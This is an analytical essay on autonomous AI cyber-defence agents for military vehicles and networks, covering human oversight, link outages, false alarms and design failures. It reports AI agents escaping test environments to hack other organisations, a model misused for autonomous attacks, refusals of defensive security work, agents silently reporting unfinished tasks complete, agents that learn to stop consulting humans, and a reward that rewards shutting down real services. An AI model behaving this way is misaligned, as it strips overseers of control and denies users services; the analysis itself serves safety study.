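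On 24 November 2026 the NCSC published advice on attackers who use automated frameworks to break into systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that such attacks mostly exploit simple weaknesses such as default passwords and misconfigured services. The agency expects AI and agentic defence to become the best answer in time, but wants organisations to get the basics right while those programmes mature. This weakens the argument that only an agent can stop an agent, but it has less force against IST-152, which assumes that an intruder will get past the basics.

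### Unpredictability and accountability

The stricter position draws heavily on debates about autonomous weapons, offensive cyber agents and AI agents in general. Not all of its arguments apply equally well to software that defends its own side's computers.

Unpredictability is a reason to keep people in the decision whatever kind of agent is used. In 2026, cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on agentic AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports their warnings that agents can behave unpredictably, that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, and that agents' actions can be hard to explain. In the NCSC's view, an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain it. The joint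 guidance, hosted by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, deals mainly with agents based on large language models, but Lohn and colleagues warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning may also adopt tactics that people do not understand.

Read literally, the NCSC's test would exclude AICA from the missions it is meant for, because nobody can monitor an agent on a vehicle that has lost its link. The agencies were writing for governments, infrastructure operators and companies, most of which can postpone a deployment without leaving a crew exposed to an enemy. The NCSC issued further advice in August 2026, after several incidents involving autonomous systems. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC asks organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and to be able to halt an agent rapidly. On a crewed vehicle, a crew member could halt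 the agent with a physical switch, without needing a radio.

Unpredictability is in one respect a greater problem for defensive agents than for offensive ones. A defensive agent has administrator privileges on equipment that its own side needs, so its mistakes affect that equipment first, whereas an offensive agent that fails may only leave the enemy's computer undamaged.

Lohn and colleagues raise accountability as a concern about defensive agents. They write that an agent might miss a new kind of attack or one it should have been ready for, overreact to an imagined threat, or fall for a deception that would not fool a person. In each case it could be unclear who was at fault or how to assess the damage. Responsibility might lie with the developer, the official who accredited the agent, the commander who set its permissions or the crew who left it running.

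The Army currently leaves decisions about accepting risk to people. This works while a person reviews the agent's output before anyone relies on it. When an agent acts during a communications blackout, the last human decision may be the one that set its permissions before departure. The commander who set them can reasonably answer for those limits, but it is less clear that he can answer for a particular shutdown four hours later, in circumstances nobody had described to him. An audit trail helps reconstruct the event but does not determine who should bear the blame.

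Lohn and colleagues do not conclude from this that governments must legislate at once. They point out that security vendors, human defenders and penetration testers (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) already raise similar questions of liability. The harm is greater on a battlefield, because a company can compensate a client for lost business but cannot compensate a crew whose radio fails under fire. Supporters of binding rules can also cite another of the 2023 findings, that companies rather than policymakers were deciding how much autonomy these systems had, and that trade secrets hid their reasoning.

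### Spread and escalation

The fear that an agent will spread beyond its intended network comes from experience with attack software. WannaCry, a 2017 worm that encrypted files for ransom, spread between computers and networks with no human direction. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), which opposes fighting AI with AI, estimates that the worm reached 3 to 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because someone had activated its kill switch. The worm stopped if it got an answer from a certain web address, so the switch did not protect computers that could not reach that address. A remote kill switch for a defensive agent would have the same weakness on a vehicle whose communications are jammed.

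The comparison with AICA is only partly fair, because WannaCry's makers built it to spread as far as it could, while IST-152 restricts AICA's copying. But the restriction works only if AICA correctly identifies friendly machines and the exceptional conditions that permit a copy. On a network that several allies share, an error like Blue-17's overwriting of Blue-23 could damage another country's equipment. Lohn and colleagues treat defensive agents that act outside their own network as a further legal problem and group them with offensive agents.

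Griffin does not need to copy itself, because it sends orders to security tools already in place across the network. That removes the danger of a runaway copy, but a single wrong decision could still reach every machine those tools control. Wayne Sok, the Army product manager for defensive cyber warfare, also worries about an enemy attacking the agents themselves. The Army would then have added to its vulnerabilities.

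In 2026, several commercial AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Sok called one such attack, by an OpenAI model on the machine-learning company Hugging Face, a "reality check". The incidents are relevant to defence because they show that developers can fail to contain an agent, although a defensive agent has no reason to attack outside systems in its normal work. Sok concluded instead that if agents can do this unintentionally, adversaries will do worse on purpose, and the Army has to get ahead of them.

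The escalation argument for human oversight applies most clearly to offensive agents. If two countries let software attack each other's networks, each side's attack can trigger the other's before any leader has considered whether to stop. An agent that deletes malware from its own vehicle is much less provocative, because the enemy has to expect to lose a tool it planted on someone else's property.

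The argument is stronger the further the agent's actions reach. IST-152's chapter on execution allows for attacking an intruder in some circumstances, and an attack launched from a vehicle by software, without any commander's knowledge, raises the full problem of autonomous offensive action. The Army also plans a project in which agents would lure attackers towards decoys and make them waste their resources, which is milder because the attacker has to come to the decoy. A defensive agent could also contribute to escalation without touching the enemy. If it shuts down a ship's radar by mistake, the crew may believe the enemy did it and respond accordingly. An on-board record of the agent's actions would reduce that danger if the crew could read it in time.

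### Which rules apply

The January 2023 text of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, with no exception for defensive ones, so its requirements for human judgement and senior review do not apply to a cyber defence agent as such. Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Even for weapons, it does not require a person to approve every action.

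The exclusion covers the agent but not necessarily the machine that carries it. An armed drone that selects its own targets is still a weapon system under the directive, so officials who review it could ask what happens if its defensive agent restarts the targeting computer in flight. An unarmed supply vehicle with the same agent would get no such review under the directive, even though a mistaken shutdown could strand it under fire.

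The law of armed conflict governs American forces whatever technology they use, and it would restrict an agent that attacked an enemy's system or damaged civilian ones. It offers a vehicle's crew little protection from their own software, because its rules on attacks concern violence against an adversary. For an agent that stays on friendly computers, the main safeguard is therefore accreditation, which Hermann says the Pentagon does not yet know how to apply to such decisions. Each command also sets its own lower-level permissions, such as those of Army Cyber Command's governance board. A command can tighten or loosen these permissions as it learns, which suits people who favour gradual change, but people who want binding rules object that a command under pressure to move faster can loosen its own limits.

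The Army faces that pressure. Pugh said in October 2026 that the Army "can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears". Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army staff's senior officer for communications, says the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed.

### The reply from the jammed platform

Supporters of autonomy have a good argument against using these programmes as a model for the battlefield, because the programmes are meant for different kinds of network. Task Force Lexington and Project Griffin work on the Army's part of a large and mostly connected network, where a person can watch an agent, stop it and reverse what it did. The Record describes Britain's planned Cyber Shield as a national scheme for AI agents to defend government networks and critical infrastructure. IST-152 did not propose AICA for such networks, and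 left office systems to central monitoring by people.

On a vehicle with no link and nobody on board, requiring a person to approve an action amounts to banning it. The agent's request goes unanswered and the malware continues to run. Where people are available, the same requirement only slows the response somewhat. Requiring approval at home therefore does not show that it is right to require it in the field.

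The reply has limits. Of IST-152's reasons for autonomy, only broken communications are specific to the battlefield. The Army cites the other two, fast attacks and scarce experts, as reasons for building agents at home, yet in October 2026 it still kept a human in the loop for all of their work. Success at home also does little to show that an agent is safe on a vehicle whose communications are jammed, because a good record under Griffin would depend on a kill switch, an undo function and staff watching the agent, none of which the vehicle would have.

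Some binding rules work without a link, however. A commander can prohibit certain actions before a vehicle leaves, and developers can build the prohibition into the software that carries out the agent's orders, so that the agent cannot override it. For example, the agent might be free to set up decoys and end suspicious connections, but unable to shut down steering or the last working radio. This would satisfy part of the stricter position and leave the agent free to act alone on everything else. It would also mean that the agent could not shut down the steering computer even if it detected malware there.

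## Whether people can be reached in time

The case for an agent that acts alone is strongest where no person could decide before malware does its damage. How often that happens depends on how long communication links stay down and how fast the malware works. The war in Ukraine has produced good public evidence about link outages, but the evidence about malware speed is thinner and comes mostly from civilian networks.

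### How long links stay down

Ukraine's forces rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to communicate on the battlefield and to fly some of their drones. Kyiv has received more than 50,000 terminals, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Starlink-leállás Ukrajnában* (2025). On the night of 24 July 2025, the service failed along the entire front for two and a half hours, a senior commander said in Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). It failed along the entire front again that September and began to recover after nearly an hour.

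An internal software failure at Starlink, not jamming, caused the July outage. Up to that point in the war, the terminals had resisted jamming. Users around the world also complained during the September outage, which suggests another general fault.

These two outages lasted about three and a half hours in all, so an intrusion at a random moment in 2025 would have had about a 0.04% chance of falling inside one. But an enemy does not choose the moment at random, and malware that switches off the radio as soon as it becomes active ensures that the link is lost during every intrusion. The IST-152 argument depends much more on such malware than on the general unreliability of satellites.

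The July outage also exposes a weakness in AICA's rule that an agent decides for itself when nobody answers. Every agent that depended on Starlink would have lost contact with its command node at the same time, for a reason unrelated to any attack. For the next two and a half hours, each could have acted on a false alarm without human approval.

Some gaps are much shorter. On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian terminals on Starlink and on Starshield, its military counterpart, began to lose their connections when they moved faster than about 160 km/h. UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained how restrictions on Starlink's operation* (2026) reports that even at 110–120 km/h, drones could lose the link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time. In the IST-152 scenario, Blue-17 waited less than three seconds for its command node to answer, so it would have treated each of these gaps as a lost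 link. A designer who knew about the gaps could make it wait longer.

The same restriction lasted about ten days for anything moving faster than the speed limit. Ukraine's Defence Ministry said on 24 October that both systems were working again at speeds above 400 km/h, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Until then, a truck could slow down to get its connection back, but an interceptor drone could not slow down and still catch its target. Ukrainian sources blamed SpaceX for the limit, while its chief executive, Elon Musk, denied responsibility for the restrictions on Starshield.

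A longer interruption for Russian units began in February 2026, when SpaceX and the Ukrainian government drew up a list of approved Starlink terminals and shut off the rest, including thousands that Ukrainian officials said Russia was using. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that Russian command had collapsed and assaults had stopped in many areas, according to Večernji list's *Rusi paralizirani na bojištu, Ukrajinci*, which notes that Reuters could not verify the claims. In Dagens' *Starlink Blackout Throws Russian Units Into Chaos Across the Front*, one Ukrainian officer described the Russians in his area as "cut off completely", but others said that attacks had slowed without stopping, and a brigade commander expected only a few weeks of relief.

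A cyberattack can also disable a link for weeks. Lohn and colleagues cite a British government statement that blamed Russia for an attack on Viasat, a satellite internet company with customers in Ukraine. According to the statement, the attack came an hour before the invasion of February 2022 and had effects across Europe. The attackers overwrote data in customers' modems, so restoring the network was not enough, and many customers had to wait for replacements.

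None of these cases involves jamming, but it seems to be common, judging by what armies pay to avoid it. Russia has invested heavily in small attack drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool now costs about $2,500, up from around $300, while a radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. An army would be unlikely to pay seven times the price of a cheap drone for cable if radio usually worked. Cable also gives some platforms a dependable link, but it is little use to a vehicle that must travel far or turn back on its own path.

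Backup links help if they don't fail together. If two links are each down 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down 0.25% of the time. Starlink and Starshield would not be independent backups for each other, because some Starshield services send their data through the Starlink network. Ukraine's Ministry of Defense began setting up backup channels after the October restrictions, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine reason for Starlink* (2026).

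Radio silence differs from all of these because a commander imposes it and can lift it. A vehicle under radio silence must not transmit but can still receive, so headquarters could broadcast a warning or forbid an action, though it would not know what the agent had found. A crew that considered the threat serious enough could break silence to ask for help, at the risk of revealing its position.

### How fast malware does its damage

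Lohn and colleagues argue that how quickly defenders discover an attack matters less than whether they can act before the attackers achieve their goals. Some attacks take months to succeed fully, while others can destroy an organisation almost at once. HermeticWiper deletes software that a computer needs to start, and a person has little chance of stopping the deletion once it begins. But the Russians were already inside the networks when defenders detected the intrusion, and their preparation gave defenders more time to notice something than the deletion itself did.

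According to *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, the first documented autonomous cyberattack came in September 2025, when the AI company Anthropic detected misuse of its Claude model. Claude directed open-source hacking tools almost independently and broke into several networks at once, despite errors in its reasoning. The paper concludes that defenders must now react to attacks that advance as fast as a language model can generate text. However, it describes a long operation and gives no interval between entry and damage. Even when each step takes seconds, an attacker can need days to reach its goal.

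The same paper reports that attacking agents often stopped after one objective, needed several attempts, or pursued a minor misconfiguration when a critical flaw was nearby. GPT-5.2 Codex completed no tasks in one test of multi-stage operations. Developers have since released stronger models, so defenders should not count on these failures continuing. The paper also lists Britain's AI Security Institute among the bodies concerned that AI agents will increase the volume and impact of cyber operations. More attacks would overload scarce analysts but would not make any single attack faster.

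The US Army's exercise of April 2026 assumed an enemy whose AI attacked faster than human defenders could respond. The Army calls the scenario hypothetical, so that speed was assumed rather than measured. After the exercise, Eubank distinguished human speed, machine speed and organisational speed. Most of the delay with HermeticWiper was organisational, since it came after engineers had published the signatures. A rule that installed new signatures automatically could have shortened that delay on any connected computer, without an agent that chooses its own response. Eubank wants to go further. He said in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* that if AI only augments people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe".

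The attacker's speed is also limited. Lohn and colleagues point out that large uploads and downloads take time, and that even an automated attacker may move slowly to avoid detection. On a vehicle, jamming would slow data theft further, because malware cannot send stolen data over a link that is down. It could store the data and send it later, but the delay would give defenders more time. Jamming would not delay sabotage in the same way, because sabotage does not require a link.

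Jamming can also cut the attacker off from its own AI. Claude runs in data centres, so an attack like the one in September 2025 needs a connection between the model and the victim. On an isolated vehicle, the malware would have to follow a plan written in advance or run a much smaller model on the vehicle's own computers, where the extra load might reveal it. Unless the attacker has a private route in, such as a hidden radio, the vehicles with the least human help therefore face less capable attacks than the fastest AI-run ones on connected networks.

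How long an agent can afford to wait depends on the outage and the attack together. The earlier rule was that waiting is worthwhile if *q* × (1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *D*. Take the example of a vehicle in an engagement, where the chance *p* of a real attack is 70%, isolating the computer does harm *B* of 60, and the malware would do harm of 100 in total. Suppose that the malware does this harm evenly over a period *T*, and that a correct reply is certain to arrive after a time *t*. The harm from delay, *D*, is then 100 × *t*/*T*, and the rule becomes

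18 > 70 × *t*/*T*

The agent should therefore wait if the reply will take less than about a quarter of the time the malware needs.

| Time until a person replies | Waiting is worthwhile if the malware needs more than |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes, over a working link | about 19 minutes |
| 2.5 hours, as in the outage of July 2025 | about 10 hours |
| 10 days, as for fast drones in October 2026 | about 39 days |

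The five minutes is an assumption. With these numbers, there is time to reach a person if an intruder spends two days exploring a vehicle, even during an outage like July's, but not if malware wipes a disk in one minute, even over a perfect link. The calculation is less useful for malware that stays harmless for a week and then strikes all at once, because waiting does no harm until the strike, when it is too late to prevent the damage. An agent that has just found an unfamiliar program usually can't determine which kind it is.

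A defender can also lengthen *T*. Lohn and colleagues suggest slowing a network, or switching it to manual operation, so that people can keep up. An agent on a vehicle might limit how much data a suspect computer can send, which is milder than isolating it. Limiting data would suit a camera or a cargo sensor better than steering, where a late command can be as bad as a missing one.

### What fits on the platform

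An agent trained by reinforcement learning can be very small and fast. Lohn and colleagues ran the winner of the second CAGE Challenge on a data-centre graphics processor and measured just under one millisecond per decision. The largest of its neural networks has 6,372 adjustable numbers, which take up about 25 kilobytes at four bytes each, so a cheap embedded processor could do the arithmetic for a decision about as quickly. Updating the neural network took 232 milliseconds, but developers can do that before the vehicle leaves.

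This agent is fast partly because its task is limited. It chose from only 36 of the challenge's 158 actions. *Grand Challenges* describes such agents as good at quick tactical decisions, such as containing an infection or changing firewall rules, and poor at tasks that need context or involve an unfamiliar network. Their neural networks have a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so developers may have to retrain an agent when a computer joins or leaves the network. A vehicle's equipment changes less often than an office's, which favours small agents. In combat, though, a shell may destroy one computer and the crew may swap in a radio from another vehicle, leaving the agent to defend a network it never trained on.

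A simple agent may also have no memory. Lohn and colleagues describe attack agents, studied by Microsoft, that could find a password in one step but not use it in the next. A defender with the same limitation could identify a piece of malware and then fail to recognise it on another computer. A Canadian training simulator shows one way to address this, which is to keep such discoveries in a separate database. The database takes little storage, but the agent has to learn when to consult it.

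Language models have broad knowledge and can reason about context, but the strongest run in data centres, so a platform loses access to them when its link is jammed. In 2023 the largest were approaching a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which at one byte each would take up about a terabyte of memory, far more than a vehicle's computer normally has. As an illustration, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs only 4 gigabytes. The computer has to read nearly all of that memory to generate each token, or fragment of a word. If it reads 100 gigabytes per second, it produces at most 25 tokens per second, so a written analysis of 500 tokens takes at least 20 seconds. That is faster than asking headquarters, but too slow to stop a wiper that has already started.

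Power limits the choice further. An armoured vehicle or a ship can easily supply a processor that draws a few hundred watts, but the same load would shorten the flight of a small battery-powered drone. Lohn and colleagues warn that even a modest increase in the size of defensive agents could require separate computers with graphics processors, and that a larger increase could require a local cluster of them. The US Army evidently expects some AI to fit, since its Project ARIA includes a "model armory" to deliver AI capabilities to frontline units. But a good result from a data-centre model is weak evidence about the much smaller model that a vehicle would have to use when its communications are jammed.

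An agent on the platform is also easier to steal. Lohn and colleagues expect adversaries to copy and reverse engineer agents that run on the devices they defend. An enemy who captured one vehicle could test attacks on its agent until one went undetected, then use that attack on every other vehicle with the same software.

### Alternatives to an agent that chooses freely

A commander can approve responses in advance. Before departure, experts would write a list that pairs each warning sign with an action, for example "if the cargo sensor contacts the steering computer, block the connection". The vehicle could follow the list with very little computing power and no link. A large language model could help draft the list while it was still available, and people could check every entry. But nobody can foresee every attack, and an enemy who obtained the list could set off its responses on purpose,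 for example by faking the sign that triggers a radio shutdown. A trained agent has the same weaknesses, though its triggers are harder to read.

A vehicle could instead return its computers to a known good state by reloading their software from a protected copy, without anyone having to identify the malware first. This could work well in the maintenance example, because the malware entered through the mechanics' equipment and could not come in that way again until the next service. But the vehicle would have to isolate or reload all of its computers together, or an infected one could reinfect the others. Each computer would also be unavailable while it reloaded, so the vehicle would need spares for steering and communications, or would have to wait until it could do without them. If the malware was already present when the mechanics made the copy, reloading would put it back.

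The agent most lacks knowledge of what the vehicle needs at that moment, and a crew member can supply it. IST-152 is probably right that few soldiers could analyse malware in combat, but they would not have to. The agent could estimate the chance of an attack and ask the driver, in plain words, whether the vehicle could do without its map display for five minutes. The driver can answer in seconds unless he is under fire, when nobody may answer. Designers would still have to choose what the agent does when it gets no answer. They would also have to keep the questions rare, because a driver who gets ten an hour will soon approve them without reading.

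The remaining option is degraded operation, in which the platform continues with fewer functions until help arrives. During the Starlink outage of July 2025, Ukrainian units flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance, the commander said in Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). However, they had lost a service and had no intruder on board. A crew with malware in its map display can switch it off and use a paper map. If the malware is in the steering, degraded operation may mean stopping, which is dangerous within range of enemy guns.

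### Which platforms need an agent

People can usually step in on headquarters and office networks. Very fast attacks there may still justify automatic responses, but responses approved in advance would cover much of that need. A warship may stay out of contact for far longer than an office, but it has room for powerful computers and a trained specialist, so its crew needs software that acts alone mainly when an attack is too fast for the specialist.

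The crew of a land vehicle may be too busy to think about a computer, and no expert will be on board, so an agent that handles the milder steps alone would be valuable. The crew can still give or refuse permission for a step that could stop the vehicle, even during a few minutes of jamming, because they are inside it.

Lost links are most visible in remotely piloted drones, but many of these drones would gain little from an agent during an outage. When Ukrainian drones lost Starshield in October 2026, their video feeds stopped while they were heading for their targets, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*. Removing malware would not have restored their pilots' view. A fixed instruction to fly home or land would often be enough, unless malware had reached the flight controls.

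The argument that autonomous agents are necessary is strongest for uncrewed platforms that operate out of contact for hours or days, such as a robotic supply vehicle or an unmanned vessel under radio silence. They cannot consult an operator, and malware has time to do its damage before contact resumes. A pre-approved response or a clean reload may still be enough if the platform can pause safely, so the need for an agent that uses its own judgement is greatest when it cannot. For example, a vessel in a narrow strait may need its navigation computer for the next ten minutes, so it cannot reload that computer at the first alarm, but waiting until it reaches open water may give the malware time to run it aground.

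## How an agent can disrupt the system it protects

The case for an agent is strongest on platforms such as an unmanned vessel out of contact, where nobody is on board to correct its mistakes. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2022) argue that autonomous defences become essential where people cannot respond quickly or accurately enough, but warn that the defences' own actions may cause functional, safety, security, ethical or moral harm.

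A functional harm is the loss of something the system does, such as carrying a request for artillery fire. If soldiers die because the request never arrived, the loss is also a safety harm. An agent does security harm if it opens a way in for intruders, for example by restoring old software with a known flaw. It might do ethical harm by keeping a headquarters online instead of a field hospital.

In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, Kott gives two reasons to expect such harm. AICA is complex, so making it highly reliable is difficult and expensive, and its purpose is to change the system it runs on. He compares it to "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that if organisations delegate authority to agents for reasons other than reliability, they should expect more mistakes. For example, when a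 vehicle's communications are jammed, its agent has to act alone, however reliable it is.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose, as an illustration, that a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, such as connections and file changes, and that 10 of them are hostile. A detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

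9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Even if the detector caught every hostile event, this result would hardly change, because it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless event in 100,000, a hundredth of its present rate.

A designer might mistake the 99% for the chance that an alarm is real and build an agent that treats every alarm as near certain. Under the expected-harm rule, a 1% chance of an attack justifies an action only if the action does less than a hundredth of the harm it would prevent. Even the idle computer on the parked vehicle has a threshold of 5%, so a 1% chance would not justify acting on it.

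A second check can help a great deal. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 9 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, and the chance that any one is real rises to 47%. But this figure assumes the two checks go wrong for different reasons. A legitimate software update can change a program's files and also make it contact new addresses, so it could set off both checks.

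The detector on a vehicle may also be crude. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) notes that the most common method in practice is signature matching, which compares activity with patterns from known attacks. Defenders favour it for its performance, but it is prone to false positives.

A forward observer might replace a damaged radio with a spare from another unit. The spare has an unfamiliar address, and its first message, a request for artillery fire, goes to a computer it has never contacted. If the detector flags the connection and the agent blocks it, the guns never receive the request and the infantry get no fire support. Crews often swap equipment in combat, and messages often take unusual routes, so a false-positive rate measured at base is likely to understate the rate in battle.

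### The right diagnosis and the wrong remedy

An agent can identify malware correctly and still cripple a vehicle by its response. On the notional vehicle Kott and colleagues describe, the autopilot and the battle management system's map both depend on the navigation system. If malware is running on the navigation computer and the agent isolates that computer, the malware can no longer spread, but the autopilot loses its position data and the map freezes. A gun that needs the vehicle's position to aim can no longer hit a distant target. Headquarters still sees the vehicle where it was ten minutes ago and may clear friendly artillery to fire on its current position.

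Kott and colleagues place abnormal behaviour of the physical platform outside the agent's scope and assume that other monitoring, manual or automatic, will detect it. The agent might therefore confirm that the malicious traffic has stopped and record a success while the vehicle it protects is drifting off the road.

In one of the architecture's examples, the agent checks what depends on an application before uninstalling it. This check misses any dependency the agent does not know about, and some dependencies appear only at certain moments. If a gun uses navigation data only when it fires on the move, a week of observation in camp would not reveal the connection.

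Milder remedies, such as restoring a changed file from a backup, can also disrupt the system. Kott and colleagues suggest this kind of short plan for a vehicle in combat. But if the file holds radio settings and the backup predates the latest change of encryption keys, restoring it undoes the key change along with the enemy's change, and the radio can no longer communicate with the rest of the unit. Ko describes the "holy grail" of cyber autonomy as deterring attacks and patching systems in real time, at scale and without disrupting normal operation.

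An agent can also start a remedy and fail to finish it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that language models refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of requests for system hardening, because safety training had taught them to avoid anything that resembles hacking. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the work by hand, but an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. This is a plausible inference, as the study examined people's requests, not working agents. An agent that had isolated the navigation computer to clean it could then refuse to do the cleaning and leave the computer offline for the rest of the mission. Telling the agent in its instructions that it may analyse threats might not help, since the study's results suggest that such statements can make refusals more frequent.

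### A badly specified goal

An agent trained by reinforcement learning pursues whatever earns it reward, and a designer can easily leave out something that users need. An appendix to the architecture report contains a good example. Alessandro Guarino, Jana Komárková and James Rowell describe AGENTX, a deliberately simple agent that protects a cloud service by running honeypots. In simplified notation, its reward is

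*R* = *a* × (attacks on honeypots / attacks on real servers) + *b* × (resources freed / resources available) + *c* × (justified alerts / false alerts)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set the relative importance of the three terms. AGENTX can start and stop honeypots, and the designers can also let it stop real servers.

Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 10 attacks on honeypots and 20 on real servers, and that 40 units of computing resources are available. The first term is then *a* × 10/20, or *a* × 0.5. AGENTX then stops a real server that uses 10 units and receives half of the attacks on real servers. Over the next period of the same length, there are 10 attacks on honeypots and only 10 on real servers, so the first term doubles to *a* × 1. The freed resources add *b* × 10/40, or *b* × 0.25. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and the alerts do not change, the reward rises by 0.75.

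The formula subtracts no points for the users who have lost their server. Tuning the weights cannot correct this, because stopping the server raises both terms whenever *a* and *b* are positive. The first term keeps growing as AGENTX stops more servers, and when no attacks on real servers are left, the formula divides by zero. Guarino and his two co-authors offered it as a proof of concept, not a design for a weapon system, but it still shows that specialists can write a reward for a defensive agent that omits the service it is defending.

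Even a reward that penalises lost services can produce the same behaviour if the penalties are badly weighted. Suppose a designer subtracts 10 points for each minute that malware is active on a vehicle and 1 point for each minute that the radio is off. If malware is active 20% of the time with the radio on and never with it off, the agent loses an average of 2 points a minute with the radio on and 1 point a minute with it off. It therefore learns to keep the radio off, and the crew misses an order to withdraw.

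This agent identifies the state of the network correctly, and more training would only make it choose the same action more consistently. A penalty of 3 points for a silent radio would reverse the choice. But the right penalty depends on the mission. Radio contact may matter little for a vehicle under repair but a great deal for one waiting for orders under fire.

### A different network

Lohn and colleagues say that a system people could trust in the field must be transferable, because real networks will not exactly match the one an agent trained on. They also say that existing defensive agents and their simulators consider fewer variables and possibilities than the famous agents that play Go or video games. A variable missing from the simulator can matter a great deal on a vehicle.

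An agent might be trained on a network in which every vehicle has two radios. Whenever it isolates an infected radio, traffic moves to the other, so the agent learns that isolating a radio barely disrupts communication. In the field, a crew then lends its second radio to another vehicle, and the remaining one is infected. If the agent's observations do not include the number of working radios, the situation looks the same as in training. The agent isolates the only radio left, and the vehicle cannot receive a warning that drones are approaching. An agent with a perfect training record can make this mistake because no training run penalised it for isolating a vehicle's only radio.

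A change of mission can make a safe action dangerous even when the equipment stays the same. Restarting the computer that aims a gun is harmless on a road march but dangerous two minutes after contact with the enemy. An agent without information about the mission would see the same computers, connections and files in both cases.

Kott and colleagues sketch a way of learning that could lead an agent to disrupt the system it protects. The agent stores past episodes, each a sequence of actions with a score for the result. In their example, it has just taken actions 13 and 76. It finds an old episode that began with the same two actions, continued with 6 and 52, and ended with a score of 0.83, so it now carries out 6 and 52. It does not compare where the vehicle was or what it was doing. If action 52 was a restart and the old episode took place at base, the agent would repeat the restart in battle.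 Kott and colleagues call the sketch highly simplified. A working version would also compare circumstances, but its designers would still have to decide in advance which ones matter.

Networks also change while the agent is working. Kott and colleagues suggest loading the agent with mission-specific data, including the network's layout. That layout goes out of date when a shell destroys a cable or an ally's vehicle joins the column. The ally's computers aren't in the agent's records and behave unlike any that are, so their messages look like an intrusion. If the agent blocks them, the two forces lose track of each other's positions.

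### Learning the wrong lesson

An agent that learns during the mission can adapt to such changes, but it can also learn something false. De Lucia and colleagues worried that if an agent's requests to the command node went unanswered, it might learn that asking is useless.

Suppose that the agent keeps an estimate of how much better it is to ask than to act at once, and that this estimate stands at 8 when it leaves base, where replies are reliable. Each unanswered request costs 1 because of the delay. After every request the agent adjusts the estimate by a tenth of the difference between the result and what it expected:

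new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate)

After *n* unanswered requests, the estimated value of asking is −1 + 9 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below zero after the twenty-first request. An agent that always takes the better-scoring option then stops asking. The numbers are illustrative, but in an outage as long as Starlink's in July 2025, an agent that asked every seven minutes would stop before the link returned.

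The greater problem comes after the link is restored. The agent no longer sends requests, so it never receives the replies that would raise its estimate again. Suppose that headquarters then sends a robotic supply vehicle new route software to take it around a mined road. The agent does not recognise the program and deletes it without asking the command node, which could have identified it in a second. The vehicle follows its old route into the mines. If the designer had made the agent send occasional test requests, they would have revealed that the link was working.

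Kott and colleagues describe an option in which the agent's databases, goals and policies all change during the mission. They leave open whether an agent should be able to alter its goals, and how far. They also suggest that it could learn its reward function in training, perhaps from a human expert who demonstrates good behaviour. The designer would then not have to write out every goal, but the demonstrations could have gaps. If the expert demonstrated fighting malware only on parked vehicles, where disconnecting a computer inconvenienced nobody, the agent could learn that disconnecting computers does no harm.

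A change in ordinary activity can also mislead the agent. An agent that treats large departures from normal traffic as suspect might learn, during a week of radio silence, that a quiet network is normal. When the silence ends and every unit reports at once, it might mistake the reports for an attack and block them when the commander needs to know where everyone is.

### Agents that work against each other

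Agents that each follow sensible rules can together do harm that none would do alone. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, Kott expects conflicts when agents have incompatible plans or objectives. One agent might move a service to a new network port to hide it from malware. A second agent detects traffic on an unexpected port and blocks it. The first detects that the service has stopped working and moves it again. If the service carries targeting data to a gun, the gun receives none while this continues.

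Jamming makes such conflicts worse because it stops the agents from explaining their actions to one another. A digital signature covers a whole message, so a single wrong bit makes it invalid. If jamming flips one bit in every thousand at random, a message of 1,000 bits has only a 37% chance of arriving intact. Radios correct many errors and discard many damaged messages, so this figure illustrates what happens when those protections fail. On a jammed network, healthy agents would produce many invalid signatures, so an invalid signature is weak evidence that an agent has been compromised.

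Suppose that one agent defends a missile launcher and another defends the radar that guides it. The launcher's agent asks the radar's agent about a suspicious file. Jamming garbles the reply, so its signature fails verification, and the launcher's agent concludes, as Blue-17 did in the 28-second scenario, that an enemy has captured its peer. It quarantines the radar's agent and cuts the connection to the radar. The launcher can no longer find its targets. The enemy needed no malware on the radar to cause this, and the jamming may have had another purpose.

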